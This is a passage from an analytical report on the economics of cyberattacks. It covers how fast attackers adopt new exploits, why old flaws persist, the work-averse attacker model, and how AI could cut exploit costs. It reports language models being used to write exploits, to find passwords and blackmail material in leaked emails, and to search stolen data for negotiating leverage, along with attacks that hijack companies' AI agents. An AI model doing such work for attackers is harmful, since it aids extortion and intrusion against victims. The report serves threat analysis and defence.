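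Flashpoint doesn't explain whether it assigns a flaw to the year of its disclosure or the year of its first exploitation. If it uses the year of disclosure, recent averages must come out low, because slow cases haven't happened yet. Suppose attackers eventually use all of the 100 flaws disclosed each year, half on day 10 and the rest at an even rate over five years. At the end of 2025, the average time to exploitation would be about 460 days for flaws disclosed in mid-2020. For flaws disclosed in mid-2025, it would be about 17 days, because only five of the slow cases would have happened, even though attackers behaved identically in both years. The Zero Day Clock does compare flaws by year of disclosure, so part of its fall must come from this effect.

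The dates are unreliable. Jericho, who works on Flashpoint's vulnerability database, points out in *Zero Day Clock* (2026) that the site defined its end point as confirmed exploitation in one place and as the availability of an exploit in another. Few people systematically recorded exploitation in 2018, which distorts the early years. For 2024, the site listed 320 zero-days, while Jericho's database had 89 and Charrier and colleagues counted 78. Jericho has a commercial stake in the comparison, but the gap is too large to ignore.

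Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's first attempt took 40% of its exploitation dates from a mislabelled feed, which recorded the publication of attack code as an actual attack. Correcting this cut the number of flaws apparently exploited before disclosure from 458 to 86. In the final version, about two-thirds of the dates are the days on which someone added the flaw to a catalogue, so the median of 298 days from disclosure to exploitation probably overstates the real delay. That median also excludes the 69 flaws with evidence of exploitation before disclosure, which they report separately to avoid mixing two populations in one average.

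None of these series describes the typical flaw, which attackers are not known to have used. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found evidence of exploitation for 3,690 of the roughly 418,000 numbered flaws in their database, or 0.9%. An average time to exploit covers only exploited flaws, so it gives a company some idea of how long it has if attackers choose a particular flaw, but not of how likely they are to choose it.

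Some of the acceleration is real. According to CSO Online's *Patch windows collapse as time-to-exploit accelerates* (2026), the security company Rapid7 confirmed exploitation of 146 newly disclosed serious flaws in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. Because this is a count, a few slow cases can't distort it as they can an average. But for flaws first exploited after a patch was released, the data up to 2023 show no acceleration in the first month, though the samples are small and not quite alike. Metrick and colleagues' percentages imply about 25 such flaws, with about 28% exploited within a week and 64% within a month. For 41 such flaws disclosed in 2023, CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* gives 29% and 56%. The fall in Mandiant's average in those years seems to come mostly from more zero-days and fewer flaws first exploited very late. The 2026 figures may differ, now that software makers are publishing so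 many more fixes.

### From first use to wide use

Time to exploit measures how soon the first attack comes, when a technique has hardly spread. At least four groups probably used a flaw in SAP's business software before the April 2025 patch, and Google's analysts saw six more use it afterwards. That summer, at least two groups had a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint before the patch, and three more used it later. In a 2012 study cited by Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, Bilge and Dumitraş looked for zero-days in data from 11 million computers and found that the volume of attacks grew by as much as 100,000 times once a flaw became public.

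Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction v6* has the best figures for the later stages, though they are old. It covers flaws disclosed in 2019, according to InfoQ's *The Attacker Defender Divide* (2021). The share of organisations that attackers targeted with a flaw took about 2.5 months to reach half its eventual peak, while defenders fixed half of their affected machines in about a month. Even so, attackers had the advantage for nine of the 15 months studied, and for 12 when attack code came out before the patch.

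A flaw stays useful to attackers for longer than its use takes to spread. The cyber-security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, found that attackers have the most success with a flaw in the two years after its disclosure (quoted in Schneier, 2024, *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days*).

A flaw can go from unknown to widely exploited in just a few months, but exploiting flaws is a conventional method. Each new flaw replaces an older one within that method, so the threat mix (the share of intrusions that use each method) can stay much the same. Quick turnover among flaws is therefore poor evidence that whole methods change quickly.

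### What fast spread requires

New techniques took a few months to spread in the case of a single flaw, one to two years for ClickFix and data theft, and decades for ransomware and voice phishing. The ones that spread quickly changed one step of an attack and left the rest alone. A gang that added data theft kept the same way in and the same victims, and negotiated much as before. Popp had to invent the whole ransomware business, and its payment step did not work until other people had built Bitcoin for other purposes.

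The labour and skill a technique requires also limit how fast it spreads. A phone-based attack needs a person on every call who sounds convincing in the victim's language, while one ClickFix page can deceive thousands of visitors. Cryptojacking through Coinhive spread within months because the service supplied the difficult part ready-made, but depending on one supplier and one coin also made the technique fragile.

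By this reasoning, AI used as labour should spread quickly, because an attacker can hand it one task at a time and keep everything else the same. Attacks on companies' AI agents may spread more slowly, because an intruder who takes over an agent still needs a dependable way to turn its permissions into money. Data theft and ransom already provide one in some cases. In others, the technique could wait a long time for a way to make money, as ransomware did before Bitcoin.

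## How long do old techniques last, and what ends them?

The software flaw that drew attacks from the most internet addresses in 2024 was six years old, according to GreyNoise's *Mass Internet Exploitation Report 2025* (2025). More than 96,000 addresses tried to exploit the flaw, which affects routers that internet providers install in people's homes. GreyNoise, a security company, records attempts to break into thousands of decoy machines it runs in 75 countries.

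### The age of the flaws under attack

Of all the flaws that GreyNoise saw attackers try in 2024, 40% dated from 2020 or earlier, about 10% from 2016 or earlier, and just over 13% from 2024. (The report's conclusion puts the share from 2020 or earlier at "more than two-thirds", but that looks like a slip, since the 40% figure appears three times elsewhere.) These percentages count each flaw once, however often attackers tried it. The flaws tried most often were older still. In GreyNoise's list of the twenty busiest targets, nine entries carry a flaw's catalogue number, and eight of those numbers date from 2018 or earlier.

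GreyNoise's decoys record attempted break-ins, though, not successful ones. A worm, which spreads from machine to machine on its own, can keep trying for years after its makers have lost interest, and the decoys can't show how many real routers it would have broken into. They also sit on the open internet, so they don't record phishing or an intruder moving around inside a company. And GreyNoise recognises an attack only once its staff have written a rule for it. It caught the first attack on one file-transfer program about six months late, partly because nobody had written the rule for the first few months.

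Cisco Talos' *2025 Talos Year in Review*, published in March 2026, ranks flaws by how heavily attackers targeted them. React2Shell, disclosed only three weeks before the end of 2025, came first, and a 12-year-old flaw came seventh. Help Net Security's *32% of top-exploited vulnerabilities are over a decade old* reports that 32% of the most-targeted flaws were at least ten years old.

That seems to conflict with GreyNoise's figure of 10% from 2016 or earlier, probably because Talos looks only at the top of the ranking while GreyNoise counts every flaw it sees. Very old flaws are a small share of the flaws attackers try, but attackers try some of them very often. A flaw can top a whole year's ranking in three weeks only if the ranking depends on the volume of attacks, which favours automated attacks over careful ones. Neither source shows much about how often targeted intruders use ten-year-old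 flaws.

Malware offers a different kind of evidence, because its developers choose which flaws it will exploit. *From Disclosure to Exploitation*, Al Alsadi's 2025 doctoral dissertation at Delft, examined more than 17,000 samples of malware written for internet-connected devices such as cameras and home routers. The malware developers used only a handful of flaws, often for years. On average, they first exploited a flaw 29 months after its disclosure, whereas Mandiant's average for all kinds of software is now about a week before the patch. The gap is understandable, since a camera that nobody updates will be just as vulnerable in two years, and attackers have little reason to hurry.

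The best evidence on how long attacks continue comes from CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which lists flaws that attackers have used. In February 2026 it held 1,526 flaws, and a data partner of Verizon had detected attacks on 991 of them over the previous twelve months. Nearly half of the 991 were attacked on 96% of days on average, and 80% of that group dated from before 2024. Attackers may have stopped using the remaining 535 flaws in the catalogue, or the partner may have been unable to detect the attacks.

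When attacks on a flaw stop, they usually don't resume. Verizon's partner followed about 1,000 flaws for six years and calculated the chance of a new attack in the next 30 days. That chance halved once a flaw had been quiet for 30 days, halved again by 90 days and again by about nine months. After a year of quiet, it was about the same as for a flaw that nobody had ever exploited. Verizon attributes this to a limit on how many exploits attackers can maintain at once. It warns that AI tools could make that upkeep easier, which would keep more old flaws in use.

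Attackers still return to some old flaws. GreyNoise's *A Blindspot in Cyber Defense* (2025) sorted exploited flaws published between 2010 and 2020 by how regularly attackers used them. Attackers used some constantly, some with occasional pauses and some in bursts. They almost entirely ignored a fourth group and then came back without warning, as they did with a 2018 flaw in Cisco's network equipment. In that fourth group, 67% of the flaws affect equipment at the edge of a network, such as routers and the gateways that let staff connect from home, compared with 30% to 52% in the other groups. GreyNoise looked only at flaws that attackers had used at some point, so its study can't show what share of old flaws ever comes back. The Verizon model suggests that any one old flaw is unlikely to return, but there are so many that a few probably will.

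### Techniques last longer than flaws

A technique in the ATT&CK catalogue is much broader than a flaw in one product, and techniques seem to last longer than flaws. In *Attackers reveal their arsenal*, Rahman, Basak and colleagues (2024) studied 667 published reports on attacks from 2008 to 2022. MITRE cites these reports as evidence for its catalogue entries, so the researchers could see which techniques each one described. After merging reports that seemed to cover the same incident, they had 10,370 mentions of techniques.

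Of the 594 techniques in the catalogue, 15 accounted for 33.2% of the mentions, and 60 accounted for about two-thirds. The researchers tested whether each technique had become more or less common between 2018 and 2022, and found 27 rising and five declining. All five were rare to begin with, and the researchers concluded that no technique had become completely obsolete.

The finding that attackers rely on a small core of techniques is solid. The finding about decline is much weaker, because the test had only five yearly figures per technique. With so few figures, a test at the usual 5% threshold detects a decline only if the technique's share fell practically every year. A technique that dropped from 40% of reports to 10%, with one small rise along the way, would count as having no trend. Five figures in random order also have a 1 in 120 chance of falling every year, so among 594 techniques,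 luck alone could produce up to five apparent declines. The 142 techniques that did not appear in any of the reports are not necessarily obsolete, because attackers may never have used them much.

Many of the most common techniques are also too general to become obsolete. The top 15 include finding out what operating system a machine runs and copying tools onto it, which intruders will need to do for as long as there are computers. Only one of the 15, a malicious attachment in a targeted email, is a way to break in, and it appears in 27% of the reports. Most of the reports are by security companies and concern spies and organised gangs, so they include little ordinary crime.

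### Why the openings stay open

Old flaws remain useful to attackers because organisations leave them unfixed, and on some measures organisations are getting worse at fixing them. Verizon examined patching at more than 13,000 organisations in 2025, looking at the KEV flaws that scanners had found at each one, whatever their age. Organisations had fixed a flaw on every affected machine in only 26% of cases, down from 38% the year before. They had fixed it on none in 16% of cases, up from 12%, and on some but not all in the remaining 58%. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43.

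Defenders don't seem to have slowed down, however. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that the median time to fix a single machine held steady at nine days. The figure comes from Abbasi's company, Qualys, which scans customers' networks for flaws and supplied its records to Verizon. Verizon's median measures something different, so a company that patches most of its laptops within a week but leaves three servers unpatched for months would do well on Abbasi's measure and badly on Verizon's.

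Organisations fixed more flaws in 2025 than in 2024, but their workload grew faster. Qualys recorded 296 million cases of a KEV flaw on a particular machine in 2024 and 527 million in 2025, across about the same number of organisations. They fixed about 216 million within four weeks in 2024 and 343 million in 2025, an increase of nearly 60%. The number still open after four weeks grew from 80 million (27%) to 184 million (35%). Qualys sells automated patching, the remedy Abbasi recommends, but Verizon draws the same conclusion about volume from these records. About 9% of cases look unlikely ever to be fixed, or roughly 47 million in 2025.

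Owners cannot patch some old flaws because the device's maker has stopped issuing fixes. Nearly 40% of the flaws that Talos ranked as most targeted in 2025 affect these end-of-life devices, which Cisco calls "unpatchable". GreyNoise criticises the router maker D-Link for refusing to patch its discontinued products while tens of thousands of them remain reachable from the internet. In the United States, CISA has ordered federal agencies to deal with end-of-life network-edge devices, but the order doesn't cover private companies (GreyNoise, 2026).

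Factory equipment can run for decades, and updating it may mean stopping production. Matthew Olney, a director at Talos, said in KBI Media's *Toast with Talos* that manufacturing is the most-targeted industry because of outdated systems with no available patches. Factories' low tolerance for downtime must also contribute, since it makes them more likely to pay a ransom.

Other old flaws survive inside newer products. Cisco Talos' *Year in Review vulnerabilities old and new and something React2* cites Log4j and PHPUnit, components that programmers build into larger applications. An application's owner may not know the component is there, or may find that replacing it breaks something else. PHPUnit's best-known flaw dates from 2017 and is very easy to exploit, and GreyNoise found criminals using it alongside a 2024 flaw in the same malware.

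Weak passwords also remain available to attackers for a long time. Verizon found that companies supplying services to other companies took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions in their cloud accounts. Publicity may help in narrow cases. In another dataset, 37% of organisations had an administrator account without multi-factor authentication on a general cloud service, but only 14% had one on Snowflake, a data-storage service. Criminals had used stolen passwords to raid many Snowflake customers in 2024, and Verizon believes this prompted most of the others to tighten their security.

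### Three techniques that did decline

Macros are small programs inside documents that automate chores such as reformatting a spreadsheet. Rahman and colleagues counted 152 descriptions of attackers tricking someone into opening a document and switching on its macros or other hidden content. Their data ends in 2022, just as use of this technique was falling sharply.

Attackers had already moved away from macros once. The Melissa virus spread through Word documents in 1999, and Microsoft later changed Office so that macros would not run without the user's consent. Criminals returned to macros around 2014, using documents to persuade readers to click the button that allowed them. In February 2022 Microsoft announced that Office would block macros in files from the internet and replace the button with a warning that users could not easily bypass. It paused the change that July after complaints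 and resumed it within weeks.

Criminals began abandoning macros before Microsoft's macro block had reached many users. The email-security company Proofpoint counted about two-thirds fewer campaigns using macros in June 2022 than in October 2021, although Microsoft had also begun switching off an older type of Excel macro. Over the same period, gangs turned to archives, disk images and shortcut files, some of which avoided the label that Windows puts on downloads. In early 2023 they tried OneNote notebooks, until Microsoft restricted those too. Gangs adopted these formats because macros were being blocked, although none worked better than a macro, which opened in a program that office workers already trusted. They still relied on persuading someone to open an attachment, but the later ClickFix technique didn't need one.

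Browser exploit kits were packages that criminals rented and hid behind web pages or advertisements. A kit checked each visitor's browser for known flaws, especially in add-ons such as Java and Adobe Flash, and installed malware without the visitor clicking on anything. In 2013 Russian police arrested the developer of Blackhole, then the leading kit, and rivals soon replaced it. Angler, the leading kit in June 2016, vanished that month within days of another round of Russian arrests, and no successor reached the same size.

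Changes to browsers probably explain the difference between 2013 and 2016. By 2016 the main browsers updated themselves automatically, had begun dropping Java and were starting to restrict Flash. Adobe announced in 2017 that it would retire Flash and ended support at the end of 2020. A few kits continued to target people who still used Internet Explorer. The arrests ended Angler, and the browser changes kept anyone from profitably rebuilding it. But email ransomware was also booming in 2016, which gave criminals an attractive alternative, and it is hard to say how much that hastened the decline. Malicious advertisements survived, and many now lead to pages that deceive the visitor instead of attacking the browser.

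Payment cards show the same process with much better figures, because banks count their losses. Britain moved to cards with a chip and a PIN between 2004 and 2006. A magnetic stripe is easy to copy, while a chip is not. The card industry's own figures for losses on British cards, in millions of pounds, were:

| | 2004 | 2008 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards | 130 | 170 | 48 |
| Lost and stolen cards | 114 | 54 | 44 |
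| Online, phone and mail-order purchases | 151 | 328 | 227 |
| All card fraud | 505 | 610 | 365 |

Theft of physical cards became less profitable almost at once. Counterfeiting rose at first, because the new chip cards still had a stripe that criminals could copy and use in countries without chip readers. It fell steeply later, as chip readers spread abroad and banks got better at spotting suspicious payments. Remote fraud, which needs no physical card, more than doubled in four years. Some of that increase would have happened anyway because online shopping was growing fast, but the shift fits the options criminals had left. By 2010 counterfeiting was down 63% on 2004 and remote fraud was up 50%. In this report's terms, remote fraud partly displaced counterfeiting. Total losses still ended up 28% lower, so criminals did not recover everything they had lost.

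### Where the pattern breaks

In all three cases, the technique declined when somebody changed the platform it relied on, not when a better technique appeared. Criminals then settled for whatever still worked. But these cases were chosen because the technique declined, so they can't prove a rule, and there are good counterexamples.

The clearest case of a more profitable crime displacing a less profitable one is malware for robbing online bank accounts. Emotet and TrickBot both began that way, in 2014 and 2016. By about 2019 their operators were selling access to infected companies to ransomware gangs, because a single company could bring in more money than a great many household accounts. Banks had also tightened their checks, but the higher profits seem to have mattered more. The change was in how the criminals made money, and they still got in largely through malicious email attachments.

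Other techniques declined without a platform redesign. Browser cryptojacking collapsed along with the price of Monero, and Cobalt Strike's Beacon faded as defenders learned to detect it. Individual flaws are a separate exception. Verizon's figures show that attackers lose interest in many of them within a year, even though plenty of machines remain unpatched. If Verizon is right that attackers can maintain only so many exploits, newer flaws displace older ones.

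Changing the platform can also fail to end an old technique. Office's earlier macro restrictions worked only until criminals learned to ask users to click to enable macros, and chips in payment cards did little to stop counterfeiting while the cards kept their magnetic stripe. Both changes left the old method available with one extra step. Office's 2022 macro block worked better because it made enabling macros much harder for victims. Even a thorough redesign protects only those who adopt it, so flaws in discontinued routers can persist however much new models improve.

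Using AI to write emails or run exploits doesn't change any of these platforms, so on this evidence AI labour alone is unlikely to end an old intrusion method. The bank-malware case suggests that AI might still displace some types of crime. If it made one type much more profitable than the others, criminals could abandon the less profitable ones within a few years, as Emotet's operators did, while still using the same intrusion methods.

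## Why do attackers keep using what already works?

Old flaws still work because some machines remain unpatched, but that doesn't explain why attackers pass over so many newer ones. Researchers have found evidence of attacks on fewer than one in a hundred published flaws. Somebody has to write and test each new exploit, and an attacker whose old exploit still brings in victims has little reason to pay for another. Security engineers have traditionally planned for an attacker who will use any available weakness, an assumption that cryptographers set out formally in 1983. That assumption is prudent for designing ciphers, but it leaves out the cost of new exploits to criminals.

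### The work-averse attacker

*The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) expresses this idea mathematically for mass attackers, who go after many interchangeable victims rather than one chosen target. Mass attackers seldom write their own exploits and instead buy or rent them from a common pool, so the model treats everyone with the same aim, such as infecting Windows machines in the United States, as a single decision-maker.

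The attacker starts with an exploit that works on a share θ of *N* machines. Owners then install patches, and antivirus products begin to detect the attack. After *t* years, *N*·θ·e^(−λt) machines are still vulnerable, where λ measures how fast this protection spreads. If 1,000 machines are vulnerable at first and λ is 0.8 a year, about 450 remain vulnerable after one year and 200 after two.

A new exploit has a fixed cost, *C*, which the attacker pays before reaching the first victim and which does not depend on the number of victims. Keeping an old exploit running costs much less. The attacker mainly has to disguise the malware again so that antivirus products miss it, which software can do in minutes. The attacker can therefore keep collecting a shrinking income from the old exploit at almost no cost, or pay *C* at any time for a new exploit that brings in more.

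*The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015) explains the decision most clearly, using a simpler version of the model. An exploit's value is the number of machines it can still reach, times the revenue from each, minus its cost. The attacker switches when a new exploit is worth more than the old one, whose cost no longer counts because it has already been paid. Suppose each exploit reaches 1,000 machines when fresh, that number decays exponentially at a rate λ of 0.8 a year, and the new exploit costs as much as 800 victims bring in. The attacker then switches once the old exploit reaches fewer than 200 machines, which takes about two years. If the new exploit costs only as much as 400 victims bring in, the attacker switches after about eight months, and at 100 victims, after about seven weeks.

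### When to pay for the next exploit

The 2021 model also allows for the fact that money now is worth more to the attacker than money later. Its formula for the best time to add a new exploit is:

T* = (1/δ) · ln[ C/r − (δ/(λ+δ)) · Δθ · N ]

δ is the attacker's discount rate, the yearly rate at which future income loses value to them, and *r* is the revenue from one machine. Δθ is the share of machines that only the new exploit can reach, so Δθ·*N* is the number of those machines. Here ln is the natural logarithm, and *C*, λ and *N* are defined as before.

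With δ = 0.2 a year, λ = 0.8, Δθ·*N* = 10 and *C*/*r* = 3.5, the subtracted term is 0.2 × 10 = 2, which leaves 1.5 in the brackets. The logarithm of 1.5 is about 0.41, and dividing by 0.2 gives a wait of about two years. If the exploit becomes 10% cheaper, the value in the brackets falls to 1.15 and the wait drops to about 0.7 years. If it becomes 15% cheaper, the value falls below 1, so the logarithm is negative and the attacker should act at once. The wait reaches zero at *C*/*r* = 3.

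Only the direction of these changes and the existence of a threshold are meaningful, because the number of years comes from a rule of thumb. In the model, the old exploit keeps earning whether or not the attacker adds a new one, so its income cancels out of the calculation. Strictly, the best time to buy the new exploit is therefore either now or never. To get a date in between, the paper assumes that the attacker stops waiting once the yearly gain from delay falls to what a single machine earns.

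The proof in Allodi, Massacci and Williams's working paper, *The Work-Averse Cyber Attacker Model*, also drops a factor of δ between two lines. With that factor restored, *C* makes sense only as a yearly charge equal to δ times the exploit's price. In the example, the attacker would wait two years and then pay 17.5 times a machine's yearly revenue for an exploit that will earn 10 times that revenue over its life, which no sensible attacker would do.

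The result is also very sensitive to cost at a realistic scale. With 10,000 extra machines instead of ten, the threshold rises to *C*/*r* = 2,001, and a cost only 0.025% above it produces the same two-year wait. In practice, attackers adopt new exploits immediately when the cost is below the threshold and wait a long time when it is even slightly above.

The two versions make opposite predictions about patching. In the 2021 formula, faster patching delays the next exploit, because the new exploit will also earn for a shorter time. In the 2015 version, faster patching brings the next exploit sooner, because the old one loses its victims sooner. Allodi and Massacci found a median wait of 117 days before attackers turned to a different flaw in server software, 214 days for Internet Explorer and 454 days for browser plug-ins. They expected owners to patch servers fastest and plug-ins slowest,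 which would favour the 2015 version, but they had no data on actual patching speeds. In both versions, a cheaper exploit makes attackers switch sooner, which is the result that matters for AI.

### Eight hundred days

To test the model, Allodi and colleagues used data they collected in July 2013 from Symantec's antivirus software, which had logged attacks on more than a million machines for up to three years. For each machine, they compared pairs of attacks to see whether the later one used the same flaw as the earlier one.

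Researchers expected repeat attacks on the same flaw to be the most common. Attacks on a new flaw in a different version of the same program should come next, because they reach new victims. Attacks on a second flaw in the same version should be rarest, because a second exploit would reach almost no new victims.

Repeat attacks on the same flaw were the most common kind in all four types of software studied. The full ranking of the three kinds of repeat attack held for plug-ins, but the two less common kinds were too close to separate for servers. In the early months after a first attack, nearly all repeat attacks used the same flaw. That share fell slowly, and attacks on a different flaw became more common than attacks on the original one only after about 800 days. After 1,000 days, the original flaw still accounted for about 20% of repeat attacks.

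Internet Explorer was the exception, because attackers used two flaws in the same version of the browser. The published exploit for one was essentially the exploit for the other with the variables renamed, so adding it took almost no extra work. The paper presents this as support for its model. That explanation is a little convenient for the one case that doesn't fit, and a single pair of flaws is weak evidence. Still, attackers did use both exploits, and this is the closest the data come to showing what mass attackers do when a new exploit takes almost no work.

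The statistical support for the theory is weaker than the size of the dataset suggests. A regression estimates how several factors together affect an outcome. In a regression on 2.3 million rows of attack pairs, the theory's main factors (the time between attacks, how hard the flaw is to exploit and how much control it gives) explained under 2% of the variation in the number of machines attacked. Adding the victims' location and habits raised the share explained to 13%.

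The data are also old and come from an unusual period. About 90% of the later attacks in the pairs targeted plug-ins such as Adobe's Flash Player, which browser makers have since abandoned. Antivirus software records only the attacks it recognises, so the data probably overrepresent familiar ones. The 800-day figure is therefore a poor guide to how long an exploit lasts in 2026. The general pattern of attackers using old flaws has held up better, since a six-year-old router flaw drew attacks from the most addresses in 2024.

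Other explanations fit the same pattern. Perhaps only a handful of people can write reliable exploits and they are fully booked, or perhaps attackers struggle to find trustworthy suppliers for the many parts of an attack. The authors think the first is unlikely because several sellers compete in underground markets, but they could not test either. This uncertainty matters less for a forecast about AI than one might expect, because AI that writes exploits would ease both a shortage of skilled people and a reluctance to pay them.

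### Followers

Lyne and MacColl reach a similar conclusion from the history of crime, in *Beyond the Hype* (2026), a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank. They argue that most cybercriminals are followers. So many organisations are poorly protected that the supply of victims is effectively unlimited, and a gang whose phishing emails work will keep sending them. Gangs innovate mainly when something cuts into their profits.

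Their main example is ransomware, which rose in the late 2010s using technical components that had been common in banking malware for nearly a decade. The business model had changed, and Bitcoin was only part of that change. Gangs also switched from targeting individuals to targeting organisations, which could pay more, and built brands, partly because victims have to believe the criminals will keep their side of the deal.

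Much of the record fits this argument, including the retreat from Office macros. Emotet's move from bank fraud to ransomware fits less well, since higher profits seem to have drawn its makers. RUSI accepts that criminals will also innovate when it raises profits. This makes the argument more accurate but weaker as a forecast, because the outcome then depends on whether AI makes a new method much more profitable than current ones. RUSI expects little adoption of autonomous AI ransomware unless existing methods become significantly less profitable.

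### If new exploits cost almost nothing

The work-averse model itself contains the case for rapid change. If *C* falls below the threshold, there is nothing to gain by waiting, and attackers should take up new exploits as fast as they appear. Allodi and colleagues point out that the traditional attacker, who uses every weakness, is a special case of their model in which exploits cost nothing. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* makes the broader point that a shortage of human labour has so far held down the number of attacks, and AI could remove it. (*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) treats this as one of three reasons why AI could disrupt computer security in particular.)

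Cheaper exploits would also change which software is worth attacking. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) calculates an attack's value as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and writing the exploit. Suppose an attacker can infect 1% of a program's users and make $5 from each. A program with ten million users then brings in $500,000, which more than covers a $200,000 exploit. A program with 10,000 users brings in only $500. Its exploit will be cheaper, because few people have checked the program for flaws, but the attacker would still lose money if it cost $20,000. If AI cuts that cost to $100, the attacker makes $400, and there are a great many small programs to attack this way.

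*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) makes the same argument about neglected components deep inside larger systems, which attackers could use as a quiet way in before moving on to something valuable. Here, cheap exploits would not only let attackers swap one flaw for another but also expose organisations that have been safe only because nobody thought them worth attacking.

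Attackers already have cheap alternatives to AI-written exploits. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, a study of underground forums, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) found that most cybercrime runs on ready-made scripts, templates and services. For someone who can copy an old script for free, a $100 AI-written exploit is an extra expense. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) add in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* that stolen passwords, exposed equipment and deception can all be cheaper than a custom exploit. These methods already cost little, so AI can't cut their cost by much.

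Finding a flaw is also only part of making an exploit. Pesoli and colleagues separate the cost of producing suspected flaws from the costs of checking them and proving that they matter. Their calculations are for defenders, but attackers go through much the same steps. Suppose an AI model lists 1,000 suspected flaws for $2,000. Checking each one takes an hour of skilled work at $100, and 100 turn out to be real. Working out whether each real flaw is usable takes ten hours at the same rate, and ten turn out to be usable. The total is $202,000, or $20,200 per usable flaw. If the AI search were free, each usable flaw would still cost $20,000.

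But that calculation assumes that people do the checking. If AI cut the cost of all the skilled work by 90%, each usable flaw would cost $2,200. Anthropic has already shown its Mythos Preview model developing exploits on its own, so AI is starting to do the expensive steps too. Pesoli and colleagues' argument is stronger for the best-defended products, where an attacker may need several flaws that work together reliably without being noticed.

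A more serious objection is that gangs may not need more victims. In 2023 the ransomware gang Cl0p used a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, to take data relating to more than a thousand victims at once. RUSI reported signs that the gang struggled to manage so many. The work-averse model assumes that revenue rises in proportion to the number of vulnerable machines. But if a gang can negotiate with only 20 victims a month, and stolen passwords already open 40 networks a month, a free exploit that opens 1,000 more may add very little. The gang could pick richer victims from the longer list, but its revenue would grow far less than the number of networks it could enter.

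After the break-in, criminals still have to negotiate, launder the payment, pay their partners and avoid arrest. Hughes and colleagues describe this dull administrative work as a key barrier to growth for many criminal businesses, and police and internet companies deliberately make it harder. Each additional victim is another possible complaint to the police and another payment to hide. Criminals who use a commercial AI service also leave records with the company that runs it, as Anthropic's banning of hundreds of accounts shows.

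The dispute is mainly about how far AI will reduce these other costs, and it will reduce them at least somewhat. Carlini and colleagues tested language models on half a million emails from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. A standard tool for finding sensitive data found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70% of the items it flagged were correct. A language model found more than 600, with over 95% correct. Running the model cost about $60 to $100 at early-2025 prices, compared with $1.50 for the older tool. The model also found compromising personal information that a blackmailer could use, including an executive's affair.

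A RUSI paper predicts that AI will affect ransomware mainly by helping gangs analyse stolen data. Gangs often steal whole databases and then lack the time, or the English, to work out what is in them. One group, FulcrumSec, has already used a language model to search stolen files for leverage during a negotiation. This could raise a gang's income from each victim without changing how it breaks in.

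*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) proposes tracking AI's effect on the cost of each stage of an attack, much as economists track inflation. This would help settle the argument. If writing exploits makes up 20% of a gang's costs and AI makes it free, total costs fall by 20%. If AI also halves the other costs, the total falls by 60%. Nobody has published reliable figures for these shares, and they must differ greatly between a ransomware gang and someone who infects home routers.

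Attackers will probably adopt new exploits faster where cost was the obstacle, such as for newly patched flaws and little-used software. Criminals who take over machines automatically, for example to mine cryptocurrency, should respond first, because they don't have to negotiate with victims. Ransomware gangs have less to gain from extra access. Neither group has much reason to give up passwords or phishing. Even in the 2021 model, an attacker who adds a new exploit keeps using the old one until patches make it useless, so cheaper exploits would add to existing attacks. That would change if, as Verizon suspects, attackers can maintain only a limited number of exploits.

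### When the target is not interchangeable

State attackers often want one particular ministry, defence company or telephone network. Allodi and colleagues leave such attackers out of their model, which depends on averages across large numbers of victims. A mass attacker loses victims gradually as owners install a patch, but a spy with one target can lose it on the day that target installs the patch, and unpatched machines elsewhere don't help. For such an attacker, a new exploit may be worth a great deal even if it opens only one network.

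According to Pesoli and colleagues, Crowdfense, a company that buys exploits, publicly offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone zero-days in 2024. The buyer pays for a tool that works reliably and that nobody else has. The tool loses value when others learn about it, so states, unlike a criminal with a working phishing kit, have reasons to keep looking for new flaws.

If exploits become cheaper, states may also use them against more targets. Carlini and colleagues argued in May 2025 that language models would help states little, because states already had the money and experts they needed and models were still worse than those experts at finding and exploiting flaws. The second point no longer holds for the models of 2026. The first still has some force for the most important targets, which a state would have attacked at almost any price. But if a custom exploit costs thousands of dollars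 instead of millions, an intelligence agency can afford to use one against a less important target, such as a regional supplier or a small embassy.

Hughes and colleagues also expect new techniques to come mainly from organisations with research budgets, such as state security services, some academic laboratories and security companies. The criminal underground has few investors, and police and rival criminals cut many experiments short. New techniques may therefore appear first in espionage and reach criminals later, once somebody has packaged them for sale.

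But states use simple methods too. In the telecoms cases Cisco reported, Chinese hackers used valid passwords and an old flaw. Using a secret exploit risks revealing it, so even a well-funded attacker has a reason to try the old methods first.

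## How many attacks already use AI?

Published answers range from almost none to almost all. In October 2026, CBS News published *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026). Mandiant's investigators, reviewing their own cases, wrote that they did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. These statements conflict less than they seem to, because the victims behind the CBS figure and Mandiant's investigators were answering different questions. The share of attacks that use AI also matters for the economics, since AI can lower the cost of attacks only for criminals who use it.

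### What ransomware victims report

The 84% comes from the *Ransomware Risk Report* (2026) by Semperis, which sells identity-security and recovery products. The polling company Censuswide questioned 1,200 IT and security professionals for it in the first half of 2026. THE Journal's *Ransomware Attacks Move Beyond Enterprise Systems to Theaten Employees' Families* (2026) breaks the figure down. About 40% of respondents reported an AI-based attack, and 44% reported that attackers had exploited their company's AI agents or systems. Only the 40% clearly describes attackers using AI, since attackers can hijack a company's AI agent without using AI themselves.

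The two shares add up to exactly 84%, which is odd. If some organisations had suffered both kinds of attack, the share that suffered at least one would be smaller than the sum. Perhaps respondents could choose only one answer. If they could choose both and Semperis added the results, the true share that suffered at least one could be anywhere from 44% to 84%.

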